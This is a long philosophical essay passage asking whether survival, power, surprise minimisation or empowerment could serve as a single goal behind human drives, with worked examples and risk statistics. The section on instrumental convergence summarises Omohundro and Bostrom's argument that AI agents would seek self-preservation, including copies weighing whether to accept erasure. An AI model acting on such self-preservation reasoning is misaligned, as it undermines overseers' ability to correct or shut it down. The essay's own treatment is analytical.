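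The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby precisely defined the goal of staying alive in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used the term *essential variables* for the bodily quantities that must stay within limits if an animal is to live, such as its temperature and blood sugar. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) says that Ashby was translating older ideas of the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon. He pictured the limits as the edge of a region in a space with one dimension for each variable. Keramati and Gutkin's model of drives uses a similar space but includes a best point, which Ashby's region lacks.

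Ashby also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected units, each with a needle that could swing from side to side. If a needle swung too far, its unit kept changing its electrical settings at random until the needles settled. As long as the needles stayed near the centre, the settings stayed the same. Grey Walter, who built robots, compared the homeostat to a cat by the fire that stirs only when something disturbs it, finds a comfortable position and goes back to sleep.

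Being within the limits now isn't enough, of course. A man who has just fallen off a cliff has a perfectly good temperature and blood sugar. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed *viability theory* to deal with this, and its central idea is the *viable state*, a state from which the agent can still act so as to stay alive. If time passes in steps, we can define the set V of viable states as the largest set of living states such that, from every state in V, at least one act leads to another state in V. The acts that keep the agent viable in state x are then

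R(x) = {u : f(x, u) is in V}

where f(x, u) is the state that follows if the agent does u in x. An agent whose only goal is to stay alive has to choose an act from R(x), and it doesn't matter which.

To find V, start with all the living states and cross out any from which every act leads to death. Then cross out any from which every act leads to death or to a state already crossed out. Repeat this second step until no more states can be crossed out.

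### A forager's week

Imagine a forager whose bodily reserves can be anything from 0 to 10 units. They fall by 2 units a day and rise by 1 for each hour he spends foraging, and he dies if he has less than 1 unit at night. He is awake for 16 hours a day. If he wakes with x units and forages for u hours, he goes to bed with x + u − 2 (or with 10, if the sum is higher) and wakes with the same amount. To have at least 1 unit at bedtime, he must forage for at least 3 − x hours:

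| Reserves on waking | Hours he must forage today | Hours left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 16 |

With 6 units, he can skip foraging today and tomorrow, going to bed with 4 units and then 2, and forage for an hour on the third day. With 10 units, he can take four days off.

All the states from 1 to 10 are viable here, because even a forager with 1 unit can save himself by working for two hours. But if deep snow permanently limits him to one hour of foraging a day, he can reach only 0 from 1 unit, so we cross out 1. From 2 he can reach only 1, so we cross out 2, and by the same reasoning we cross out all ten. A forager who has 10 units when the snow comes will live for nine more nights, but he won't be in a viable state on any of them.

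Without the snow, he uses 730 units in a year and can draw at most 9 of them from his initial reserves. He therefore has to forage for at least 721 of his 5,840 waking hours. Over a longer period the initial reserves matter less, and the requirement approaches two hours a day, leaving the other fourteen waking hours unassigned.

Even a more dangerous world might not give him much more work. Suppose storms sometimes make foraging impossible for three days. He needs 7 units on the morning a storm begins to survive it. If he has 6 units this morning and knows that a storm will start tomorrow, he must forage for three hours today, when he otherwise wouldn't have to forage at all. If storms come without warning, he must try to have 7 units every morning. But he only has to build up this reserve once, and again after each storm, and he still eats an average of 2 units a day, so the storms affect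 when he has to work far more than how much he has to work.

The goal also leaves open when he works. If he forages for exactly two of his sixteen hours each day, there are 120 ways to choose the two hours, and about 358 trillion timetables for a week. The small bird at dusk had a tie between two patches once it had 4 units of reserve. The forager has such ties nearly all the time, even before we count the choices about what he does when he isn't foraging.

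These numbers are invented but aren't absurd. The anthropologist Richard Lee estimated in the 1960s that !Kung adults in the Kalahari spent between 12 and 19 hours a week getting food. Critics pointed out that this excluded cooking and making tools. When Lee counted those and other housework, the total came to a little over 40 hours. Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day still has about 70 hours a week left.

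Aubin knew that R(x) usually contains many acts, and he studied rules for selecting one. Under his *inertia principle*, the agent carries on with whatever it is doing until its viability is at stake. This rule is sensible if change takes much time or effort. But an agent could change its occupation every morning for variety and be just as viable, so anyone who prefers inertia to variety must have some reason besides staying alive.

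### Whether value grows out of staying alive

Some philosophers of biology think that staying alive is the source of all value. Their movement, *enactivism*, traces minds to the precarious, self-sustaining activities of living creatures, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If they are right, the other things people care about may derive from staying alive, and that goal could be relevant to the forager's fourteen hours after all.

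Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, start from Kant's description of an organism as both cause and effect of itself. The leaves and roots of a tree keep one another going, whereas the parts of a clock serve somebody who wants to know the time. Kant thought that people can't help seeing purposes in organisms, but he never settled whether the purposes are really there. Weber and Varela argue that they are, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. A living body constantly replaces its matter, so it exists only as long as it keeps doing this, and it can always fail. Food and poison therefore matter to it in a way that nothing matters to a stone. Weber and Varela conclude that even the simplest organism has a perspective of its own, and they call our "Yes!" to our continued existence "the mother-value of all values".

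Their evidence for this last claim is partly introspective. We know from our own case what it is to want to go on living, and they think this lets us recognise the same purpose in a bacterium that swims away from a repellent chemical. A sceptic may well doubt that we can learn about a bacterium's purposes by introspection. Even if we can, so far we have only a distinction between living and dead, which Ashby already had.

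In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, tried to account for degrees of doing well or badly with the concept of *adaptivity*. In the definition that Barandiaran and Egbert quote, an adaptive system that is close enough to the limits of viability distinguishes moving towards them from moving away, and acts to reverse any movement towards them. By this definition, a man whose fever is rising is doing worse than a man whose fever is falling, although both are alive and may have the same temperature. Barandiaran and Egbert thought this the most complete definition available, but complained that it didn't specify how close is "close enough" or how to measure the movement.

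They simulated a very simple cell to make the idea exact. The cell contains a substance that uses food to make more of itself, and that also decays. If A is the concentration of the substance and F the concentration of food, A changes at the rate

−0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

If F stays at 1.4, a cell with A = 2 gains the substance at a rate of 0.2, and A rises until it levels off at about 7.57. A cell with A = 1.5 loses the substance at a rate of about 0.18 and will die unless it gets more food. The dividing line at this level of F is about A = 1.76. If F stays below about 1.1, all cells eventually die, however much of the substance they start with.

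Barandiaran and Egbert use the term "viable region" for the states from which a cell will live even if its food supply doesn't change. This is narrower than Aubin's set of viable states, which also includes states from which a cell can save itself by moving, so "safe region" is a clearer name here. For a cell that is outside the safe region but can still be rescued, they define the smallest constant increase in food that would get it to safety in time. These increases make up the *normative field*. The increase is large for a cell that is short of both food and the substance, and small for one with plenty of the substance, which has time to spare. A cell behaves as it should to the extent that its movements change its food supply in the direction of the field.

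Barandiaran and Egbert then let their cells swim like the bacterium *E. coli*, which goes straight while food is increasing and turns at random when it isn't. One cell started too far from the food and died, even though it was heading the right way near the end. Another twice swam in the wrong direction and recovered each time. Barandiaran and Egbert can say that this second cell made two mistakes and lived. They couldn't say this if the only standard were whether the cell is dead.

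"Mistake" may not be the right word. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo (2013), in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, argue that explaining some living processes by dispositions can be more illuminating than calling them all normative. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, and nobody thinks it has made a mistake if it doesn't. They draw on Wittgenstein, who held that somebody isn't following a rule if whatever seems right to her is right. Barandiaran and Egbert partly anticipate this worry by admitting that their cells respond only to food, and so follow the norms blindly. *Behaviour and the Origin of Organisms* (2023) describes a closer connection, in which simple entities, perhaps even the antecedents of life, regulate their surroundings in response to their own health.

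Even if the normative field works as its inventors hoped, its value is zero inside the safe region. Barandiaran and Egbert write of a cell there that "there is nothing that the system has to do".

The forager is admittedly never in such a safe region, because he would starve from any level of reserves if he stopped foraging. Barandiaran and Egbert expect some organisms to be like this and stay alive by continually reversing a decline. The field would then always point him towards food, but in the long run it could never require more than two hours of foraging a day. Whittling and singing don't affect his food supply, so the field doesn't distinguish between them.

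Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, makes this a general objection to enactivism. He argues that, on the most precise definitions enactivists have offered, their norms only forbid states that threaten an organism's viability, and that among the other states "there are no differences of value". This was originally deliberate. *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, founded the movement. It rejected the idea that evolution finds the best design, and held that evolution only eliminates what doesn't work. Barrett doubts that a value of mere persistence can "scale up" to explain creativity and enjoyment.

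He also doubts that it can explain growth. On his reading of Di Paolo, an adaptive system aims only to restore itself, never to become a new version of itself, though the repair sometimes happens to leave it better organised than before. This description would fit a man who learns to cook because his wife has left him quite well, but not a woman who starts learning Portuguese on a quiet afternoon, because she has nothing to repair.

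Barrett considers the enactivist reply that one organism can contain several "selves", each of which maintains itself and has its own norms. A habit might count, or a social role. If the woman already spoke Portuguese, neglecting it might threaten her identity as a Portuguese speaker, which would give her a reason to practise that had nothing to do with food. This is an attractive way to describe people who already have commitments. But Barrett's objection applies to each of these selves, since the norms of each self rule out only what would end that self. They also can't help the woman decide which self to acquire. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that an organism might have several safe regions separated by danger, like islands. A fisherman and a clerk might live in different regions, and the norms of each region would give neither of them a reason to move.

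Barrett thinks enactivists may need norms that recommend as well as forbid, but he sees why they hesitate. They want an organism's norms to come from its own activity, but it is hard to see how self-maintenance could produce a norm in favour of anything beyond itself, and Barrett offers no solution.

One could answer him more directly that living states do differ in value, because some are further from death. A forager with 10 units of reserves can live through a storm that would kill him if he had only 1. This is a good point, but it changes the forager's goal from just staying alive to making his death as unlikely as he can.

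### Maximising survival

This more demanding goal leaves far fewer ties between options. Suppose the forager has done his two hours and is thinking of whittling a stick. He has perhaps one chance in ten million of cutting himself and dying of the infection. If sitting still involves no risk, this goal requires him to sit still.

The goal of survival can also determine which of the two languages the woman should study. If the Portuguese class moved to a town ten miles away and met twice a week for fifty weeks, she would drive 2,000 miles to attend. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration counted about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023. At that rate, the driving would add about 1 in 40,000 to her chance of dying this year (a slight overestimate, since the count includes pedestrians and cyclists). She can study Italian at home. Unless the class has some offsetting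 benefit to her health, she should study Italian, however much more she would enjoy Portuguese.

For people choosing a career, official statistics provide a start. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes an annual census of fatal injuries at work, and the rates for 2023 include these:

| Occupation | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in a year | Chance of dying this way over 30 years at that rate |
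|---|---|---|
| Logging workers | 98.9 | 2.9% |
| Fishing and hunting workers | 86.9 | 2.6% |
| Roofers | 51.8 | 1.5% |
| All workers | 3.5 | 0.1% |

Other things being equal, a person who wants the best chance of staying alive should therefore never become a roofer if she can get an average job, no matter what it pays or how much she loves working outdoors. Other things aren't quite equal, though, and the census leaves out most deaths from illness. A roofer gets more exercise than a clerk but also more sun, and finding out which of them is likely to live longer would take a lot of research. This difficulty is like the one with the two mushrooms, and better statistics would remove it.

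Few people choose this way, and we can roughly estimate how far they depart from it. American government agencies assign a money value to small reductions in the risk of death, based largely on how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million per death prevented. At that rate, about $6,400 a year would compensate for the additional risk of death from being a roofer rather than an average worker, which is about 48 in 100,000 a year. Somebody who maximised her survival would take that risk only if she could use the money to reduce some other risk by more. The figure is an average from imperfect studies, and what people accept isn't necessarily what they ought to accept, but it shows that most people would have to live quite differently if their goal were to maximise their survival.

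A defender can fairly reply that the goal is less silly than this makes it look. Somebody who wanted to live as long as possible would take walks, eat vegetables and keep up with her friends rather than hide in a cellar. Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues combined 148 studies in 2010 and found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50 per cent higher odds of surviving the study period. Some people may have lost friends because they were ill, so the association probably overstates the benefit. But if much of it is real, visiting a sick neighbour might help her live longer.

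If survival is her goal, she should visit the neighbour only as long as the visits lengthen her life, and stop if the neighbour turns out to have something infectious. If her doctor offered a pill that lowered her risk of death as much as friendship does, she would have no further reason to see the neighbour or her friends. Pursuing survival may well lead her to many of the things in a good life, but only in the amounts that help her live longer.

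### How long, and as whom

"Maximise survival" isn't yet a definite instruction, because it doesn't specify a period. Imagine a patient who will live for exactly five more years without an operation. The operation kills 5 per cent of patients immediately, and the others live for exactly twenty more years. The better choice depends on the measure:

| What the patient wants to maximise | With the operation | Without it | Better choice |
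|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being alive in 1 year | 95% | 100% | No operation |
| Chance of being alive in 10 years | 95% | 0% | Operation |
| Chance of being alive in 30 years | 0% | 0% | Tie |
| Average length of remaining life | 19 years | 5 years | Operation |

Maximising the average length of life seems a natural way to avoid choosing a date, but it can require a patient to accept a high risk of dying today. Suppose one treatment guarantees twelve more years, and another gives forty years with a probability of one third and otherwise kills the patient today. The second has the higher average, at 13.3 years, so a patient who maximises the average must accept two chances in three of dying today. He could reasonably think that this isn't what he meant by wanting to survive.

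Very distant dates don't help either. Everyone now alive will presumably be dead in two hundred years, so if the goal is to be alive then, all acts rank equally. The more modest goal of staying alive has the same problem. The forager's states were viable only because the example ignored ageing. If "staying alive" means staying alive for ever, no human is in a viable state, and R(x) is empty.

What the goal of survival requires also depends on what counts as the same agent. People seldom have to think about this, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some artificial agents would. He observes that a software agent might easily switch bodies or make exact copies of itself, so it need not care much about preserving any particular body or copy. Suppose a program runs on two machines, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being destroyed. If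 the program survives as long as one copy does, its chance of being destroyed is 1 per cent. If each copy cares only about itself, each faces a 10 per cent risk. On the first view, one copy should let itself be erased if this makes the other safe enough, but on the second it should refuse.

Bostrom suggests that for an agent that can change its body and memories at will, keeping the same goals might be a key part of surviving. That may be the best available account of survival for such an agent. But on this account, the agent can't get its goals from the goal of survival, because it must already have some other goal to keep.

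People can face a mild version of the problem too. Suppose a drug would give the woman ten extra years of life but erase all her memories and change her character. She should take it if survival means the continued life of her body. But if it means the continuation of the person who remembers her childhood and dislikes boats, taking the drug is close to suicide. More medical knowledge wouldn't help her decide which of these to care about, and neither would her wish to survive, because she first has to decide what counts as surviving.

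### Between too little and too much

Someone who wants survival to guide her choices therefore faces a dilemma. If the goal is only to stay alive, it permits nearly everything that people find hard to choose between. If the goal is to maximise survival, it can decide many of those choices, but often by differences in risk that hardly anybody cares about, and it rules out things that few people would give up. (Anyone who makes survival the standard of value, as Ayn Rand did, has to say which of these she means, or give the word some richer sense.)

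As a compromise, she could set a limit on risk, such as refusing any option that adds more than 1 in 1,000 to her chance of dying in a given year. Careful people seem to live roughly this way. The limit would rule out few legal jobs, and it would permit the evening class. But the goal of survival doesn't determine whether the limit should be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The lower the limit, the more she lives like someone who maximises survival, and if she raises it because life would otherwise be dull, she is weighing survival against something else.

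She could also give survival priority by choosing whatever she likes best among the options that are about equally safe. She would then need to say how much difference in safety "about" allows, which brings back the limit, and she would need to know what she likes best. Under this compromise, survival usefully narrows the options, but the choice among those that remain depends entirely on her other goals.

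Somebody might accept the more demanding goal with all its consequences. It is coherent for a man to avoid cars, roofs and infectious neighbours, and not to mind a dull life as long as it is a long one. We can't refute him by pointing out that other people wouldn't want to live like that. But the proposal was supposed to help people who have ordinary drives and don't know what to do next, and most of them would find that he had solved a different problem from theirs.

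### Survival as a means to almost anything

Survival may seem a plausible candidate for the goal behind all the others partly because it is so useful for achieving them. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have certain "basic drives", including self-preservation, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Bostrom credits him with the underlying idea and develops it into what he calls the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some things are useful for achieving a wide range of final ends in a wide range of situations, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

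Bostrom argues that an agent with a final goal for the future can often help bring it about if the agent still exists then. It therefore has a reason to try to survive, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. He imagines an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. That agent would have a reason to keep existing at least until it had finished counting.

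(Omohundro's "drives" are not drives in the sense of hunger and thirst. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an inner push that willpower may or may not resist. Nearly everyone in a modern society has good reason to file a tax return, he remarks, but we wouldn't normally say that people have a drive to do it.)

We can work out how much survival is worth as a means. Let a be the chance that an agent's end comes about if she lives, and b the chance that it comes about if she dies. A precaution that raises her chance of living by d then raises the chance of her end by

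d × (a − b)

If the woman's only goal is for somebody to restore the boat, a might be 0.8, and b might be 0.1, since a friend could finish the job. A precaution that adds 1 percentage point to her chance of living therefore adds 0.7 of a percentage point to the chance that the boat is restored. If her goal is instead to learn Portuguese, b is zero, because nobody can do that for her after she dies, so her survival is worth more to her.

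Survival sometimes gets in the way of an agent's end. A captured spy whose only end is to protect a secret that nobody else knows might have a = 0.9 and b = 1, since he can't reveal it once he is dead, so a − b is negative. The hunger strikers in the Maze may have thought their case was similar. Because of such cases, Bostrom says only that agents would care about their survival "under a fairly wide range of conditions".

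An agent who values survival as a means will also risk it when doing so serves the end better. Suppose the woman can restore the boat by hand, with a 50 per cent chance of success and no danger, or use an old crane that has a 1 per cent chance of killing her and raises her chance of success to 80 per cent if she lives. If the boat has a 10 per cent chance of being restored after her death, its overall chance with the crane is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 79 per cent. If the boat is all she cares about, she should use the crane, whereas someone who maximised survival would not. Her goal of restoring the boat determines how much risk she should accept for a better chance of success, which the goal of survival couldn't do.

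Bostrom's thesis is about what agents are likely to pursue, and he applies it mainly to artificial agents far more intelligent than people. It also affects what anyone can infer from a wish to survive. An observer might think it equally likely that a stranger's final goal is to restore a boat, to learn Portuguese or to look after a neighbour. He then finds out that she wants to stay alive. If 95 per cent of the people with each of these goals want to stay alive, the three remain equally likely. Her wish to survive would help him work out her goal only if it were more common among people with some of these goals than among people with others.

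The same holds when the woman observes herself. If she finds a strong wish to live, this doesn't show that her other aims are means to living, since she would have that wish too if living were a means to them. She may also want to live for its own sake. Bostrom thinks agents with motives like ours often place some final value on survival. But in that case survival is one final end among several, and she needs to know how much it weighs against the others.

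A person who hasn't yet found an end can still take some practical advice from Bostrom's argument. Whatever the woman comes to care about, she will probably need to be alive for it, and health and some money would help. So she has a reason not to spend the year drinking heavily or gambling her savings. But this reason doesn't help her choose between the boat, the two languages and the neighbour, as long as she takes ordinary care with each. If she spent the whole year preserving herself for some later purpose, she would probably end it in good health but would still have to choose that purpose.

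## Other candidates for the single goal

All drives may serve a single goal other than survival. Fitness explains the drives of animals better than survival does, but hardly anybody wants it. Other writers have proposed power, predictability and the freedom to act. A better goal than survival would have to explain behaviour that shortens life, such as a hunger strike, and help the woman with the free year choose between the boat, the languages and her neighbour.

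### The will to power

In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), Friedrich Nietzsche warned psychologists against treating self-preservation as the chief instinct of living things. He wrote that "a living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength", and that staying alive is only a frequent result. He called this tendency to discharge strength the *will to power*. He thought a theorist who wants few principles should do without the instinct of self-preservation, which he considered a superfluous purpose inherited from an inconsistency in Spinoza.

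The passage is one paragraph long and offers no evidence, and the demand for few principles counts against the will to power as much as against self-preservation. But Nietzsche's proposal fits some behaviour that is hard to explain as a pursuit of survival, including play. The zoologist Robert Harcourt reported in 1991 that 22 of 26 fur seal pups killed by sea lions at a colony in Peru had been playing in the shallows. Selection can still favour play, since practice may make the surviving pups better swimmers. But a pup that cared above all about its own safety would presumably stay on the beach, while one with strength to discharge would go in.

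Sleep is harder to fit into Nietzsche's theory, because an exhausted man who goes to bed isn't discharging any strength. A follower of Nietzsche can reply that the man is gathering strength to discharge tomorrow, but then every act either uses strength or saves it, and no behaviour could count against the theory.

The will to power is also of little use as advice. The boat would use the woman's muscles, and learning Portuguese would give her command of a language. Even giving up both might express the will to power, because Nietzsche described Stoicism as tyranny over oneself. He asked the Stoics, who advised people to live according to nature, why anyone should "make a principle out of what you yourselves are, and must be". The same question applies to anyone who takes the will to power as her guide, because if all her options express it, she will follow it whichever she chooses.

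Nietzsche also thought that each drive would gladly rule the others, and that a philosopher's morality reveals the order of his deepest drives. On this view, lives differ in how their drives are ranked. The woman would need to know whether her sympathy outranks her love of making things, and she can't work that out from the premise that both would gladly rule.

### Freud's drives towards life and death

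Sigmund Freud had long divided the drives into self-preservation and sex, and he thought that people generally seek pleasure. By 1920, when he published *Beyond the Pleasure Principle*, he no longer thought that pleasure-seeking was enough to explain behavior. Soldiers with war neuroses kept dreaming about the events that had harmed them, and patients kept re-enacting painful episodes from childhood. Freud inferred a compulsion to repeat that could override the search for pleasure.

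Freud then made a much bolder claim, that drives are urges to restore an earlier state of things. Lifeless matter came before life, so he concluded that the aim of life is death. On this theory, a rabbit that runs from a fox is avoiding a premature death so that it can die in its own way. He now grouped self-preservation with sex as *Eros* and set both against the *death drives*, to which he attributed aggression and self-destruction.

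Although Faris counted Freud among the believers in a single principle, Freud's theory has two. Together they cover nearly every act, since one that doesn't preserve or create something can usually be described as destructive. Freud admitted that the argument was speculation and often far-fetched, and his biographer Ernest Jones wrote that no biological observation supported a death instinct. The theory also doesn't help the woman choose between the languages, since Eros would presumably favour both equally. If she were torn between restoring the boat and smashing it up, she would need a way to weigh one group of drives against the other, which Freud didn't provide.

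### Making sensations match expectations

A more recent candidate, from neuroscience, is minimising surprise. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses a theory of brain function with this as its overarching principle. Karl Friston developed the best-known version, the *free-energy principle*. Roughly, an agent acts to keep its sensations close to what it expects.

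Here, the "surprise" of a sensation is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the agent's model of the world gives to that sensation. A sensation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate exactly, so the agent reduces *free energy*, which is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise. It can do this by revising its beliefs about what is causing its sensations, or by acting to change the sensations. Over longer periods, learning and evolution also change the model.

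The swimmer in the cold lake has a body that "expects" a temperature near 37 °C, whatever she consciously believes. Cold is therefore surprising in the technical sense, and she can reduce the surprise by getting out. The set point of her drive has become an expectation. If the expected values form a bell curve around a set point s, with standard deviation σ, the surprise of an actual value x is proportional to

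(s − x)²/(2σ²) + a constant

Apart from the constant, this is the hiker's squared deficit with a weight of 1/(2σ²). The weight is larger the more narrowly her body expects a variable to vary. For the hiker to choose water over food, thirst needed more than five thirds of the weight of hunger, so the expected variance (σ²) of her water must be less than three fifths of that of her food. The principle thus turns the missing weights into expectations, but someone still has to find out what those are without looking at what she chooses.

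### The dark room

An agent that wanted only to avoid surprise should apparently find an empty dark room and stay there, because almost nothing unexpected happens in one. But monkeys and people dislike such places. In 1953 the psychologist Robert Butler shut rhesus monkeys in a dim box, and they learned which of two coloured doors to push when the only reward was a short look outside. At about the same time, researchers at McGill University paid students $20 a day to wear translucent goggles and lie in a cubicle, and few lasted more than two or three days.

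Friston and colleagues reply that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as on its sensations. In a room that is always dark, the sensations don't vary. But an agent that gives darkness a probability of 1 in 100 gets a surprise of about 6.6 bits each minute, while one that gives it 99 in 100 gets about 0.01. Some animals have evolved to live in caves and can be expected to stay there, whereas people will leave because they have evolved to expect more varied surroundings.

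This raises the question of why a person in the room doesn't simply come to expect darkness. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says he could lie there and correctly predict that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. They add that an agent can correct a mismatch between prediction and world in two ways. A thirsty woman who predicts that she will drink can fetch some water, or she can stop predicting it, which is easier. The theorist could make "I drink when I'm thirsty" a prediction that no evidence can change, but people who are fasting, or who learn that the water is unsafe, evidently do change it.

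Friston answers that people have predictions about themselves, including that they don't linger in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone think this is either false or trivial. They compare it with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that if everything people like counts as reinforcing, the word explains nothing. Similarly, if leaving the room is enough to show that a person predicted she would leave, staying would have shown that she predicted she would stay. The prediction would then explain neither choice, just as the old instinct of argumentativeness didn't explain why people argue.

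Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), reply that agents make optimistic predictions, some of which resist correction. For example, an animal's body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, which makes the animal look for food. How strongly a prediction resists evidence depends on its *precision*, the agent's confidence in it. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, while others gain it through habit or from parents and peers. They suggest that in a hunger striker, a social or ideological expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the expectations about his body.

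This avoids the circularity if an experimenter can measure precision before seeing what the striker does. Placebo studies suggest this may be possible, since subjects' relief from pain varies with how confidently they expect it. But Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, argue that optimism reintroduces desires under another name, because which predictions count as optimistic depends on what each person wants. They imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily variable at its proper level. Most people would still leave. To explain why, the theorist has to add optimistic predictions about friends and hikes, or about solitary meditation if the person is an ascetic.

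Pessimistic predictions are a further problem. A man who predicts he will drink too much tonight may bring less cash to stop himself. If he acted only to make his predictions come true, he should drink all the more. Sun and Firestone consider the reply that his real prediction differs from the one he reports, but this would mean that people are remarkably ignorant of their own predictions.

Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, traces the difficulty to a theory that has no desires, drives or reward signals. In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), he had argued that the proposed solutions either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. He thought that the free-energy principle might avoid these objections as a highly idealised model, but that real agents could be consistent with it while having many different kinds of motives. If so, knowing that someone minimises free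 energy would hardly help us predict what they want.

### Where the particular goals enter

The 2012 article is a conversation in which its three authors disagree. Thornton, the information theorist, imagines robot cameras at a football match. They all reduce surprise, and they behave differently only because their models differ. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, one camera calculates its probabilities from the image alone, which makes blobs unsurprising, so it does nothing. Another has a model that predicts texture, so it wanders about until it finds a tartan flag. A third has a model of football, recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

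Friston replies that in any given environment one model has the lowest free energy, and selection would favour that one. The philosopher Clark doubts that the principle can identify the best of the many animals that share a wood. Friston thinks an observer could in principle rank them by their average surprise. But even if beetles ranked above owls, an owl couldn't use that result to decide where to hunt.

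The woman's case is similar. Suppose her model gives a probability of 0.8 to spending the year on the boat and 0.1 to spending it on Portuguese. The boat has a surprise of about 0.3 bits and Portuguese about 3.3, so she should restore the boat. If we swap the two probabilities, she should learn Portuguese. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that once a theorist has defined an organism and its niche, and thereby its initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term error. If so, her initial expectations already contain whatever eventually favours the boat. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) compares models with and without built-in preferences and similarly finds that the point at which free energy is lowest depends on which kind of model the modeller assumes.

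### Progress, play and free food

More general expectations might explain why people explore. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent that minimises error over the long term will act curiously, since what it learns now helps it predict later. Sun and Firestone ask how long the long term is. A terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip won't have much time to use better predictions.

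Van de Cruys has a version that doesn't depend on a distant benefit. He and his colleagues suggest that people adopt goals more readily when they are reducing error faster than they expected to. What attracts the agent is progress in reducing uncertainty, and a room that is already predictable offers none. With invented figures, and an agent that expects no progress, three ways of spending a month might compare like this:

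| Activity | Error at the start | Error at the end | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying on the sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Watching static on a television | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Learning Portuguese | 10 | 6 | 4 |

This fits ordinary curiosity quite well, because people get bored both with what they already know and with noise they can't learn to predict.

Some animals also do more than their bodily needs require. In 1963 Glen Jensen gave 200 rats a choice between a dish of free pellets and a bar they could press for the same pellets. Many kept pressing, and rats that had earned more pellets in training earned a larger share of their food. Allen Neuringer reported in 1969 that pigeons pecked a disk, and rats pressed a lever, for food identical to the food in an open cup beside them, even when they hadn't first been trained or deprived of food. Earned food relieves no more hunger than free food and takes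 more effort to get, so hunger can't explain the preference.

Cats are an exception. In a study published in 2021, Mikel Delgado and colleagues offered 17 pet cats food in a puzzle and on a tray, and the cats ate more from the tray.

Ian Inglis and colleagues, who reviewed such experiments in 1997, proposed that animals work for food even when free food is available because this keeps them informed about other sources in case the free supply fails. They noted that hungry animals do this less, which fits the proposal if information is less valuable to an animal that needs to eat now. If they are right, the behaviour would help the animal survive in the long run, even if the rat simply likes finding things out. But a rat might also press because it likes the click and movement that come with an earned pellet, or likes making something happen. The experiments suggest that hunger isn't the only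 motive, but they don't show which of the other explanations is right.

If the woman's single goal were to make progress in learning, she could use it to rank her options. She might choose Portuguese over Italian because she finds it easier to improve at. But she would also have to drop Portuguese when her progress slowed, and stop visiting her neighbour once she could predict his stories. Somebody who loves learning above all else might accept this. But most people who visit a sick man do so at least partly for his sake, and a goal of reducing their own uncertainty leaves out that motive.

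### Keeping options open

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much influence an agent's actions can have on what it later perceives. Unlike Nietzsche's will to power, it has an exact definition, which Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out:

empowerment = max [H(O) − H(O | A)]

A is a sequence of actions and O is what the agent perceives afterwards. H is *entropy*, which measures in bits how varied or uncertain something is. H(O) is the variety of what the agent might perceive, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what it did. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

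A man at a crossroads who can take any of four roads, each to a different village, has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. His empowerment is zero in a locked cell where he sees the same wall whatever he does. It is also zero if he has four buttons that each light one of four lamps at random, because the outcome varies but he can't control it (2 − 2 = 0). A dead man's empowerment is zero too, so an agent that wants empowerment has a reason to stay alive, and usually to seek health, money, knowledge and freedom as well.

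It can break some ties that survival can't. Portuguese has over 200 million speakers and Italian fewer than 100 million, so Portuguese might give the woman a wider range of conversations. But the answer depends on how far ahead she looks, since neither language will help much next week. It also depends on which conversations she counts as different.

Empowerment is less helpful when she has to commit herself. Suppose that with her savings she could start any of eight projects, which gives her 3 bits. If she buys the boat, she can only restore it or leave it to rot, which gives her 1 bit. Empowerment measures what she could do, so by that measure she should keep her money, and she should still keep it next year unless her circumstances change. People marry, have children and take vows knowing that these choices close off others, and some take vows partly for that reason.

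Another candidate is the *maximum occupancy principle*, which Kiefer also discusses. It rewards an agent for varying its actions, and the states they lead to, as much as possible over its whole future. Food is then only a means to further activity. In a simplified case where only actions count, an agent with four equally likely acts gains 2 bits a step, a dead agent gains nothing, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the agent spends one step eating, with no variety in its actions, and then lives indefinitely, its total is 0 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 18 bits. If it skips the meal and dies after two steps, its total is 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 bits. The agent therefore eats, even without a built-in hunger drive.

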